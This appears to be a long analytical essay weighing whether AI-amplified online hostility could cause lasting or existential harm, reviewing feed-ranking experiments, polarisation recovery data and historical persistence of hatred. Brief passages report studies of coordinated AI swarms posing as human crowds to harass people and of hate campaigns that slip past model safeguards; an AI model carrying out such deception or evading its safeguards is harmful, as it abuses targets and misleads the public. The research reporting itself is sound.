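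Polarisation in the simulation had tipping points that were hard to predict. Once it passed a critical level, it became extremely difficult to reverse, and it did not fall along the same path by which it had risen. According to RPI, a shock at first brought members slightly closer together, but this did not last if they were already too polarised. The release describes a failure to unite against an outside threat as a warning that the divide may be "irreversible through democratic means".

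*Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* (Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) presents a different model, in which technology makes it easier for people to find and interact with one another. The model has two stable states, one in which group identities are weak and social connections are mixed, and another in which identities are strong and people keep to their own group. Making contact harder again did not readily restore the mixed state.

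These simulations go further than the single equation because their hysteresis emerges from assumptions about how individuals behave. Two different sets of assumptions produced it, which makes it more plausible that real polarisation could work this way. But neither model shows that a real country has passed a tipping point, or where one would lie, and Macy and colleagues called for empirical research on tipping points and possible countermeasures. Both models also concern polarisation, which can rise without any increase in abuse. Even a legislature's inability to heal its own divisions would fall far short of damage from which the world could never recover.

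### Permanent before anyone can know

A change can become permanent long before anyone has evidence that it has. Greaves describes an imaginary case called Secret lock-in, in which a totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for most people, who organise a resistance and hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But the regime has powerful AI that makes its rule permanent, and only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else might go on hoping for the rest of human history. Their hope would be rational given what they knew, but it could not come true.

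Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over. As with the approaching comet in the objection to Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, later discovering that the regime was permanent would be bad news but not a second catastrophe. We get this result if we use objective chances. We can also get it with probabilities based on the available evidence, if we ask whether the discovery makes the regime any more permanent, which it doesn't, instead of how bad things look afterwards. Greaves prefers this approach, though she doubts that the other would lead people to spend resources badly.

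In a less dramatic example from the equation, two societies both have hostility at 1 after the original pressure has gone. One could produce a counter-pressure of −0.5 if it tried, while the other could never go beyond −0.2. Only the first can recover, but a survey of hostility would find no difference between them until one of them tries. Researchers who study natural systems have the same difficulty. Rosier and colleagues, quoted by Buhr and colleagues, write that without prior knowledge of a system it is generally impossible to tell whether it has passed a tipping point, except by reversing the pressure and watching what happens.

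People can also make the opposite mistake and declare that social media has already done irreversible damage. They usually have no better evidence about the future than the resistance in Greaves's story. Twenty years of failed attempts at reconciliation would show that those attempts were too weak or too short, but a stronger one might still succeed. Nobody can observe permanence directly, so a claim that damage is permanent needs an explanation of what would stop people from recovering.

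### Acting before the evidence is in

If people wait for proof that damage is permanent, they may get it only when it is too late to help. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mainly for environmental decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974) made the classic argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. As Sunstein recounts it, they considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging when nobody yet knew how valuable the forest would turn out to be. Preserving the forest keeps open the option of logging it later, once people know more, and that option is worth paying something for because logging cannot be undone.

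Option value is the value of keeping a choice open. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses its title term for the value of the information that people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. The argument can also support early action, because sometimes people have to act now to keep their options open. Sunstein summarises this approach as "act, then learn".

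Suppose, with invented numbers, that hostility in a country is rising. There is a 20 per cent chance that within a year it will pass a tipping point and cause a permanent loss of 100 units. Otherwise it will fade harmlessly. A temporary programme costing 10 units would keep hostility below the tipping point for that year, by the end of which researchers would know whether it was dangerous. If it was, a lasting cure would cost another 30. The government has three choices:

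- Doing nothing has an expected cost of 0.2 × 100 = 20 units.
- Paying for the cure at once costs 30 units.
- Running the temporary programme, and paying for the cure only if necessary, has an expected cost of 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 16 units.

The temporary programme has the lowest expected cost. Without the chance to learn, the lowest expected cost the government could achieve would be 20 units, so that chance is worth 4 units. Now suppose hostility is just as likely to become dangerous, but people could repair the damage afterwards, at a total cost of 40 units including the harm done in the meantime. Doing nothing would then have an expected cost of only 8 units, and the government should wait.

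The argument for acting early holds only if the danger is reasonably likely. If the probability of a permanent loss is q, the temporary programme beats doing nothing only when 10 + 30q < 100q, so q must be above about 14 per cent. The loss also has to be large. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but needs no special policy to prevent it.

Delay also gains nothing if people cannot learn more in the meantime, as the OECD chapter says. If the government knew no more at the end of the year, it would have spent 10 units and would face the same decision again. Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whatever people decided to do. This assumption may be false for hostility. A programme that keeps hostility low may also prevent anyone from finding out whether the hostility would have faded by itself, so the government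 might go on paying for the programme indefinitely.

Precautions can also do irreversible harm. In Sunstein's example from climate policy, moving away from fossil fuels may increase reliance on nuclear power, which carries its own lasting risks. A programme against hostility might give officials censorship powers that they never relinquish. If this had a 5 per cent chance of happening and would cause a permanent loss of 100 units, the programme's expected loss would rise from 16 to 21 units, making it slightly worse than doing nothing.

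Some problems may also be better left to later generations, who will probably be richer and know more. Sunstein takes this argument seriously but replies that waiting may leave them with fewer choices. His reply is especially strong if hostility damages a society's ability to repair itself, because greater wealth may not help people who can no longer cooperate well enough to use it. Flexibility is also not always desirable. Sunstein observes that societies sometimes bind themselves on purpose, as with constitutions, and a country might reasonably make its protections for journalists and minorities very hard to undo.

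In practice, option value may be too small to change a decision. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about how to value the forest. Existential stakes can create the opposite problem, making almost any precaution seem justified. If the permanent loss were a million units instead of 100, the temporary programme would be worth running at a probability of only about one in 100,000. But the same chance that the programme itself would cause an equally large loss would cancel the benefit. Very high stakes make it more important to estimate the probabilities on both sides, and nobody has good estimates for hostility.

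### Tests for a social harm

Five tests follow from these distinctions. To be an existential catastrophe, a harm must meet the tests of scale and duration and also destroy enough of the future's value. The other three tests help establish whether the damage is likely to last.

- Scale. The damage affects humanity as a whole, and no healthy society remains that could help the others to recover.
- Persistence after the cause ends. Hostility stays high, or its effects remain, even when the original pressure has gone.
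- Blocked remedies. The remedies that might work are out of reach, or someone or something prevents people from using them.
- Loss of repair capacity. People have lost the institutions, skills or trust they would need for recovery, and are unlikely to rebuild them.
- Duration. The damage will probably last for most of the future that humanity would otherwise have had, which means far longer than a few generations.

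## How far AI increases online hostility

Even if online hostility could do lasting damage, only the hostility that AI adds would count as a harm from AI. Most large experiments on how platforms rank posts have found small effects or none. Researchers know much less about machine-written abuse, and one of the few large studies of language models' effect on a real forum found that debate there became slightly more polite.

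### Whether hostility has risen at all

The longest record of online conversation shows no steady rise in hostility. Avalle, Di Marco and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent interaction patterns across social media platforms and over time*, collected about 500 million comments posted on eight platforms over 34 years. They scored each comment with Perspective API, a Google program that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and counted it as toxic if it scored above 0.6. On Usenet, a network of discussion groups older than the web, 5 to 9 per cent of comments between 1989 and 2005 were toxic. In the Facebook and Twitter data from 2009 to 2023, the figure was 4 to 8 per cent.

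Long conversations were more toxic than short ones, but toxicity did not usually rise as a conversation went on, and people left toxic conversations no faster than civil ones. Avalle and colleagues conclude that human behaviour matters more than the design of any one platform. However, they measured the share of comments that were toxic, and the number of toxic comments can grow greatly while that share stays constant. Six per cent of the 2.1 million comments in one Usenet dataset is about 126,000, while 6 per cent of the 363 million in the Facebook news dataset is about 22 million. These datasets are samples, so the difference between them does not measure growth, but far more people post online now than in 1995.

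A stable average can also hide changes in individuals. Blumer and Kleinberg (2024), in *Tracking Patterns in Toxicity and Antisocial Behavior Over User Lifetimes*, followed users through nearly 500 million comments on Reddit and Wikipedia over 14 years. Before 2013, people tended to become less toxic the longer they stayed on a site, but after 2013 they tended to become more toxic. The average can still stay stable if polite newcomers keep arriving. Ranking algorithms may not be the cause of the reversal, despite the timing, because it also happened on Wikipedia, where editors do not see one another's comments through an engagement-ranked feed.

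The internet doesn't seem to turn many peaceful people hostile either. *Social media users experience more political hostility* (Bor, Marie and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries and found that in every country, people who were hostile online were also hostile offline. These people also cared more about status. *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility* (Bor and Petersen, 2021) used eight studies with 8,434 participants to test whether online settings make people more hostile, and found little evidence that they do. Bor and Petersen suggest that politics feels nastier online partly because aggressive people are more visible there than offline.

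Readers also overestimate how outraged other users are. In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users, soon after they had posted, how outraged they were, and readers' guesses were consistently higher. AI could still be partly to blame, because ranking software determines how visible a hostile minority is.

Disagreement about AI is also a new source of online hostility. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online communities that discuss AI, found that the toxicity rate in the most polarised ones rose from 2023 to 2024 and then levelled off. It classed 35.6 per cent of 14,433 posts in pro-AI communities as toxic, and 29.1 per cent of 41,447 in anti-AI ones. Broader discussion of AI stayed largely civil. In one anti-AI forum, 84.1 per cent of the toxic posts attacked AI systems, which presumably did less harm than attacking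 people.

### What ranking selects

Most large platforms rank posts by engagement, using software to predict which posts a user will click on, like, share or reply to and showing those first. People often reply to posts because they disagree with them, so favoring posts that are likely to get replies may promote ones that annoy users.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X, formerly Twitter, about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, in the autumn of 2024. They then used a language model to identify the values expressed in those users' feeds. Posts from accounts that people followed tended to match their values (average correlation 0.30), but the algorithm tended to promote values that users ranked lower (−0.15). In code that Twitter published in 2023,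 a predicted reply had up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suspect a feedback loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and therefore see more of them, though they say experiments still need to test this. A post can also express unwelcome values politely, so their result is only indirect evidence about hostility.

An earlier audit, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), measured hostility directly. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent posts from accounts they followed. The users then rated both sets without knowing which was which. The posts chosen by the algorithm expressed more animosity towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard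 deviations (a measure of how widely results are spread). In a bell-shaped distribution, a shift of that size would move a result from the middle to about the 59th percentile. The political posts it chose also expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations, which would move a result from the middle to about the 77th percentile.

Reading the posts the algorithm chose made people feel worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. People also said they wanted its political posts less than those in the chronological feed. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted, animosity fell, mostly because the new ranking removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

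### What hostile posts do to readers

Making hostile posts more prominent would matter less if readers soon forgot them. Experiments that change people's feeds and then survey them have produced mixed results.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a significant effect on affective polarisation, or dislike of political opponents. Switching it on moved users' views on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations, but switching it off did not move them back.

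A more targeted experiment did change how people felt. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; final version in *Science*, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. For a week during the 2024 election campaign, a browser extension moved these posts down some participants' feeds and added more of them to others' feeds. The 1,256 participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more became 2.48 degrees colder.

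This is good evidence that hostile posts can affect feelings, but the size of the effect is uncertain. One group saw about 91 per cent fewer hostile posts than its control group and the other saw about 23 per cent more, yet their feelings changed by similar amounts. If every hostile post had the same effect, the first group's feelings should have changed far more. The margins of error allow for that, since the true warming could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, but the difference had disappeared by the final survey.

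*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest and oldest of these experiments. During the 2020 election, the researchers worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to change the feeds of some of 23,377 users for three months, cutting the share of content from politically like-minded sources from about 54 to 36 per cent. Those users saw less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of political attitude changed detectably. The study could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, but could not detect effects a quarter of that size, which is about what some later experiments have found. The researchers also selected posts by the politics of their source, so the content they reduced included posts that were not hostile, such as a like-minded friend's holiday photographs.

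Ranking may have a larger effect on what people write. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million of their posts. Users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage expressed more of it later, and two behavioural experiments with 240 people supported the idea that the feedback caused the increase. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) points out that this research concerns what people express, not how angry they feel. But even an insincere insult can hurt its target. If an algorithm shows outraged posts to more people, the users who write them will probably get more likes, learn to write more of them and give the algorithm more to promote. There is evidence for the separate steps, but none of these studies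 measured the whole loop.

### Machine-written hostility

Language models make it easy to produce insults, but they can also help people write more politely. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) studied millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and compared them with the same period a year earlier. Left-leaning authors' comments moved further left and right-leaning authors' comments further right, but hostility scores fell by about 0.004 and toxicity scores by about 0.002. The fall in toxicity was enough to move a typical comment from the middle of its group to the least toxic fifth, mainly because most comments' scores were so close together.

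Wang and colleagues used signs such as length and predictable wording to estimate which comments had involved a language model. Those comments were more likely to echo the views of the post they answered, which strengthened agreement among allies and softened disputes between opponents. Yet politeness improved most among the forum's most active authors, whose writing showed little sign of AI help. The researchers suggest that polite AI-assisted comments changed the forum's norms. But something else, such as stricter moderation, may have made the forum politer that winter. The study also measured only text, so people may have disliked their opponents as much as before.

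*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and Kolbe, 2026) repeated an earlier study of machine-written hate speech and found that newer language models had safeguards against producing it. But it also reproduced two sophisticated kinds of hate campaign from the original study, and a newer moderation program resisted such campaigns only slightly better than its predecessor. People can also avoid safeguards by using a model without them.

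The most alarming predictions concern swarms, large groups of AI-controlled accounts that remember past exchanges, coordinate and adapt to responses. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), which Nick Bostrom co-wrote, describes how thousands of false personas could harass a politician or journalist while looking like a spontaneous crowd. By the time investigators realised that the critics were machines, the victim might have left public life. This would be worse than ordinary trolling because each account could tailor its abuse and respond to the victim's replies.

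Schroeder and colleagues say this may happen, but there is little evidence of it so far. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the danger in Africa, finds that the components already exist but that nobody has yet shown that fully autonomous swarms are widely used. Earlier influence campaigns also had less effect than many people feared. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran false Twitter accounts during the 2016 U.S. election, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that relying on human staff limited that operation's speed and scale, and that it also aimed to spread distrust.

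AI accounts that interact only with each other do not necessarily reward abuse. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examined a social network populated by AI agents. For most of the agents that posted toxic content, toxic posts got slightly less engagement than their other posts. Toxic agents also clustered together less than toxic people do. On a scale where zero means no clustering, the agents scored 0.10 and a comparable human network scored 0.20. But agents may behave quite differently when they interact with people.

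Researchers have only recently begun to test groups of humans and AI agents under controlled conditions. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) describes an experiment whose first wave, run in November 2026, compared all-human discussions with mixed ones in which the AI agents were either generic or given human-like personas. Even good results from such experiments would not show how much of the abuse people receive comes from machines, and neither do studies of what models can write. Studies of text also miss fake sexual images, which may hurt their victims more than insults do.

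### AI that reduces hostility

Platforms use AI to find and remove abuse, but it is hard to tell how much abuse there would be without it. In Avalle and colleagues' data, 13 per cent of comments were toxic on Gab and 10 to 19 per cent on Voat, two sites with little moderation. These figures are well above those for Facebook and Twitter, and lighter moderation may be part of the reason. But sites that promise not to remove posts also attract people whose posts other sites have removed. Usenet also had little moderation, but its figures were close to those of the large modern platforms.

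Changing the ranking is a gentler remedy, and there is better evidence for it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) tested five alternative algorithms on 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election. All five used language models or similar classifiers. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, a second also demoted insults and outrage, and a third added news from reliable sources with varied politics. The other two favoured posts that challenged political stereotypes or that supporters of both parties would find valuable.

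Taken together, the algorithms reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other fell by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The two most effective algorithms, one that also demoted outrage and one that added news, reduced the index by 0.042 and 0.044 standard deviations. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds a day more on X, so a company would not necessarily lose its audience by making its feed less divisive.

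The improvements were small, and users reported slightly worse experiences on average, perhaps because some of the algorithms replaced posts they valued. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. Their expectation is reasonable but untested, and some users might move to a platform with more hostile posts.

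AI can also talk people out of false beliefs, at least in experiments. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they believed and discuss it with a language model that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had a language model draft statements summarising a group's views on divisive political questions. Participants preferred these to statements by human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

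People who volunteer for a discussion are probably easier to reach than people who send threats. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment with a harder group, 893 people who had recently posted toxic comments on Reddit. With the help of seven large Reddit communities, the researchers invited them to talk with a chatbot. Human moderators rarely attempt such conversations because they are exhausting, but a chatbot can hold thousands of them. Someone may be civil to a chatbot and then go back to insulting strangers, so the outcome that matters is what they post afterwards.

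### From hostile words to violence

Hostile speech is a much more plausible first step towards a catastrophe if it can lead to violence. The best-known statistical evidence on this comes from Germany. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Müller and Schwarz compared attacks on refugees with posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. When such posts became more common, attacks increased more in towns with many Facebook users than in otherwise similar towns with fewer. The difference largely disappeared during internet or Facebook outages.

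The outages make this much stronger evidence than a correlation alone, because they happened for reasons unrelated to refugees. But an outage cuts people off from everything on Facebook, including private messages they might use to plan an attack. So the study is evidence that access to social media can help violence spread, but it does not isolate the effect of ranking or any other AI. People also wrote the party's posts, during a bitter national argument about immigration.

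In Myanmar, army operations that began in August 2017 drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and called the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission did not estimate how many attacks would have happened without Facebook, and said the link between posts and real-world violence needed independent examination. Facebook probably made the hatred easier to spread, but the army had persecuted the Rohingya for decades before most people in Myanmar had internet access, and soldiers under orders did much of the killing.

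Evidence that recommendation software turns people into extremists is weaker. *Intelligent Systems, Vulnerable Minds*, a review of AI and radicalisation, cites an early audit which found that YouTube often guided viewers from milder far-right channels to more extreme ones. Other research suggests that YouTube began to steer some viewers towards mainstream media after it changed its system around 2019. Milli and colleagues cite studies in which people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, which suggests that many were already looking for them.

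It is also unclear whether reducing political dislike would prevent much violence. Stray and colleagues note that scholars disagree about whether affective polarisation leads to violence or to support for undemocratic behaviour. Their algorithms reduced polarisation but had no significant effect on support for partisan violence. The reduction was so small, though, that this is only weak evidence that polarisation and support for violence are unconnected. The cases of Germany and Myanmar lend some support to one step in the claimed chain from hostility to catastrophe, the step from hostile speech to violence within a country already in conflict.

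### From individual feeds to whole societies

Most experiments on ranking change what a few thousand people see while everyone else, including the politicians and journalists who write many of the posts, carries on as before. They therefore reveal little about what would happen if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. If ranking has led politicians and journalists to write more hostile posts, even the chronological feed will contain more hostility, and comparing it with the ranked feed will understate the algorithm's influence. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that short-term changes in feeling may fade, in which case the comparison would overstate the lasting effect.

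The experiments are also very short compared with the trends they are meant to explain. According to Stray and colleagues, the gap between Americans' feelings towards the two parties has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, or 24 degrees in total. If better ranking narrowed the gap by 1.5 degrees once, it would reverse a sixteenth of that growth, but if it did so every six months, it would narrow the gap by 30 degrees in a decade. Stray and colleagues think the effect had probably levelled off by the end of their experiment, since users usually adapt to a new algorithm within about three months. Ranking cannot have caused most of the long-term growth, because much of it came before platforms ranked posts. Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed only in 2016.

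The feed experiments all took place in the United States, most of them around an election, with volunteers whom researchers could survey and often track through a browser. Results might differ in a country with weaker courts or a recent civil war. In the survey by Bor and colleagues, people in less democratic and less economically equal countries reported more online hostility. Hostility might damage democracy, undemocratic governments might provoke hostility, or something else might cause both. The survey was taken at one time, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

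Long records, such as the one Avalle and colleagues assembled, cover decades, but there is no similar world without recommender systems to compare them with. Li and colleagues argue that safety tests of single AI outputs can miss harms that build up through repeated use. Short experiments on feeds can miss such harms too, which is a reason to run longer studies but not evidence that the harm exists. A platform could introduce a less divisive ranking system in some regions two or three years before others and let outside researchers compare the regions. That would give politicians, journalists and ordinary users time to change what they write, and researchers could count threats and attacks as well as survey people's feelings.

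## Whether societies recover from hostility and distrust

Many countries have recovered from severe political hostility, though usually after a war, a revolution or some other upheaval. More than half of the recoveries that researchers could follow for at least a decade ended in relapse. In some places, hatred or distrust has outlasted its original cause by a century or more. The evidence ranges from experiments lasting a few weeks to comparisons across six hundred years, but none of it concerns damage to every society at once.

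### Switching the algorithm off

Gauthier and colleagues came close to testing whether damage lasts after its cause is removed. In their experiment on X, switching the algorithm on moved people's political opinions, but switching it off did not move them back. At the start, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. Among those who started on the chronological feed, 40.9 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic one had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4 per cent of those who didn't switch.

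The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm changes which accounts people follow. Those who switched it on were more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of political activists. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so posts from these accounts would still appear after users switched the algorithm off. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on would contain 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

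This looks like small-scale hysteresis that users could easily remedy by unfollowing accounts, although nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. The researchers compared two groups, and people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in unmeasured ways, such as wanting more control over what they see. The lasting change was also in opinions, not in affective polarisation, so there was no increase in dislike to reverse. According to the University of St.Gallen's summary of the research, *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks the experiment lasted. If so, they may also take longer to shift back.

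Gauthier and colleagues describe two experiments in which people deactivated Facebook. The first, in 2018, reduced political polarisation. The second, during the 2020 U.S. election, reduced reported votes for Donald Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance. These results suggest that some of a platform's influence wears off once people stop using it. However, people who leave Facebook lose its news, their friends' posts and the accounts they follow, as well as the algorithm, so we cannot tell from these experiments which of these mattered.

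Anger seems to fade quickly. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), another version of the paper by Piccardi and colleagues, reports that people who saw more hostile posts were angrier while scrolling but not measurably angrier after the experiment.

Public debate may also change in ways that surveys of individuals miss. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) found that a chronological feed made debate less segregated overall. Without the algorithm, users spread their attention more evenly across the accounts they already followed, instead of concentrating on those popular with similar users. But people can spread their attention more widely without disliking their opponents any less.

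### Countries that became less polarised

Historical records cover much longer periods and much worse conflicts. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Reducing Pernicious Polarization* (2022), the political scientist Jennifer McCoy and colleagues looked for countries that had recovered from extreme political division since 1900. They used ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project that asks experts how far each society is split into hostile political camps. A score of 0 means supporters of opposing camps are generally friendly to one another, and 4 means they are generally hostile.

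The researchers called polarisation "pernicious" when the score was above 3. They counted a recovery when the score dropped by at least 0.4 points, fell below 3, and stayed below 3 for the rest of a five-year period. They found 211 periods of pernicious polarisation between 1900 and 2020, and 105 recoveries.

In 58 per cent of the other 106 periods, polarisation was still pernicious in 2020 or had fallen too recently to judge. If we leave those out of the total, about 70 per cent of periods ended in recovery. This figure is probably too high, because the unfinished periods may include some of the hardest to end. The share is similar for countries, as 82 of the 117 that had ever been perniciously polarised had recovered at least once.

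Many recoveries did not last. The table shows what happened in the ten years after each recovery and how many of the countries that got through those years relapsed later.

| Next ten years | Recoveries | Relapsed later, by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation stayed down | 48 | 19 |
| It rose substantially or stayed just below 3 | 34 | 20 |
| It rose above 3 again | 16 | Already relapsed |
| Too recent to tell | 7 | Unknown |

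Of the 98 recoveries old enough to judge, 55 had ended in relapse by 2020. Hungary, for example, recovered after communist rule ended in 1989 but was perniciously polarised again by 2010. Relapses are bad for the people who live through them, but they are not evidence of permanent damage, because a country can recover more than once. Senegal has recovered and relapsed several times.

Recovery usually followed an upheaval. Thirty-six of the 105 recoveries came after a change of regime, 24 after a civil or foreign war, 15 after independence and three after a foreign intervention. The largest single group, with 23 recoveries, followed a change from autocracy to democracy, and 61 per cent of these lasted at least ten years. Only 27 recoveries happened without a major shock or a change in the type of regime.

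However, upheaval does not necessarily reduce polarisation. The researchers selected cases of recovery and examined what came before them, so we cannot learn from the study how many wars and revolutions left a country as divided as before. They call the patterns they found descriptive, not explanatory. In some cases, polarisation may have helped to cause the war and then subsided because one side won.

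Established democracies have few examples to follow. Seven recoveries took place within electoral democracies, which hold free elections but protect rights and the rule of law less strongly than liberal democracies, where no recoveries were recorded. This is weak evidence that liberal democracies cannot recover, because very few have become so polarised. France was above the threshold only in 1968 and then fell back below it, though it isn't on the list of recoveries for that period, perhaps because its score fell too little. The United States passed the threshold in 2015 and was still above it when the data ended.

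A lower score is also not always an improvement. The list of lasting recoveries includes Russia from 1926 to 1930 and Cuba from 1959 to 1963, when one-party governments suppressed their opponents. If one camp can no longer speak, the two camps may appear to get along. Myanmar's score fell from 3.82 to 1.84 between 2007 and 2014, three years before the army drove out the Rohingya. V-Dem's question concerns political camps, and a majority that agrees about politics may still share a hatred of a minority.

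The scores are uncertain. On average, five to seven experts rate a country, and much of what they rate happened long ago. An expert who knows that a civil war broke out may remember the years before it as more hostile than they seemed at the time. V-Dem adjusts for differences between raters, partly by having some of them rate several countries, but it cannot remove this hindsight bias.

Institutions may also stay damaged after hostility falls. The Carnegie Endowment paper describes earlier research which found that severe polarisation was especially harmful to democracy, but that large reductions from severe levels brought no matching extra improvement. A country could therefore recover from hostility and still have weaker courts or less trustworthy elections than before.

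### Hatred that lasted six centuries

Some hatreds are far older than V-Dem's records, which begin in 1900. In *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), Voigtländer and Voth traced antisemitism in German towns back to the Black Death, the plague that killed at least a third of Europe's population between 1348 and 1350. Christians in many towns accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered them. The two economists studied 325 towns that had Jewish communities both in the Middle Ages and in the 1920s, to see whether those with plague-era pogroms (mob massacres) were still more antisemitic nearly six centuries later.

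Towns that had a pogrom during the plague were more likely to see violence against Jews in the 1920s. There were attacks in 19 of the 232 towns with a plague-era pogrom (8.2 per cent), but in only one of the 88 towns without one (1.1 per cent). The exact ratio is unreliable, because one more attack in the second group would have halved it, but voting followed the same pattern. In 1928, the Nazi Party's average vote share was 4.0 per cent in the towns with a pogrom and 2.7 per cent in the others. Wertheim and Königheim are only 6.4 miles apart, but the Nazis won 8.1 per cent in Wertheim, which had a pogrom, and 1.6 per cent in Königheim, which didn't.

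Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so in many towns the hatred apparently survived for generations with no Jewish residents. Voigtländer and Voth argue that parents passed it to their children, and that festivals, religious plays and sculptures may have helped. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a massacre of 1337 every year until 1968. Most of these towns were small, and few outsiders moved in before the nineteenth century.

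The hatred did not persist everywhere. In towns that had belonged to the Hanseatic League, a trading alliance in northern Europe, a medieval pogrom no longer predicted antisemitism in the twentieth century. The connection was also weaker in southern towns that were open to trade and in towns that grew quickly after 1750, mostly through migration. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that newcomers disrupted how parents passed attitudes on to their children. This is plausible, but we might then expect hatred to have persisted more strongly in remote towns, and the researchers found no sign of that.

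Even where hatred persisted, it did not always lead to violence. More than 90 per cent of the towns with a medieval pogrom had no recorded attack in the 1920s. The study also compares towns with one another, so it cannot show that hatred stayed at the same level for six centuries. The same towns could remain the most antisemitic while hatred rose and fell across the country. Germany's antisemitic parties, for example, had become almost insignificant by 1914, before antisemitism grew again during and after the First World War.

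Old local hatreds made the persecution of Jews somewhat worse, but a more tolerant local history gave them little protection from a hostile national government. Among towns with a synagogue, attackers in the Nazi pogrom of November 1938 damaged or destroyed it in 94 per cent of those with a plague-era pogrom and 79 per cent of those without. Aachen had no record of medieval violence against Jews, but the Nazis deported at least 37 per cent of its Jewish residents, compared with 44 per cent in Würzburg, which had a long history of massacres.

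### Mistrust after the slave trade

Distrust can also last for generations. *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (Nunn and Wantchekon, 2011) compared estimates of how many people slave traders had taken from each ethnic group with a 2005 survey of about 20,000 people in 17 African countries. Respondents said how much they trusted their relatives, their neighbours, their local council, and members of their own and other ethnic groups. People from the most heavily raided groups were less trusting on all five questions, about a century after the trade had ended.

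Distrust would have been a sensible response to the slave trade, which set people against those close to them. In the 1840s, a missionary in Sierra Leone asked 144 formerly enslaved people how they had lost their freedom. Just over 40 per cent said someone had kidnapped them, and almost 20 per cent said relatives or friends had sold them. Parents who had seen this had good reason to teach their children to be suspicious, but that suspicion may have lasted long after the danger had passed.

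Another possibility is that the groups who lost the most people were less trusting to begin with. To test this, Nunn and Wantchekon looked at how far each group had lived from the coast, since traders took more people from groups near the sea. In Africa, groups that had lived nearer the coast were less trusting, but they found no similar pattern in Europe or Asia. This makes it more likely that the slave trade caused the distrust, though other effects of living near the coast could still have contributed.

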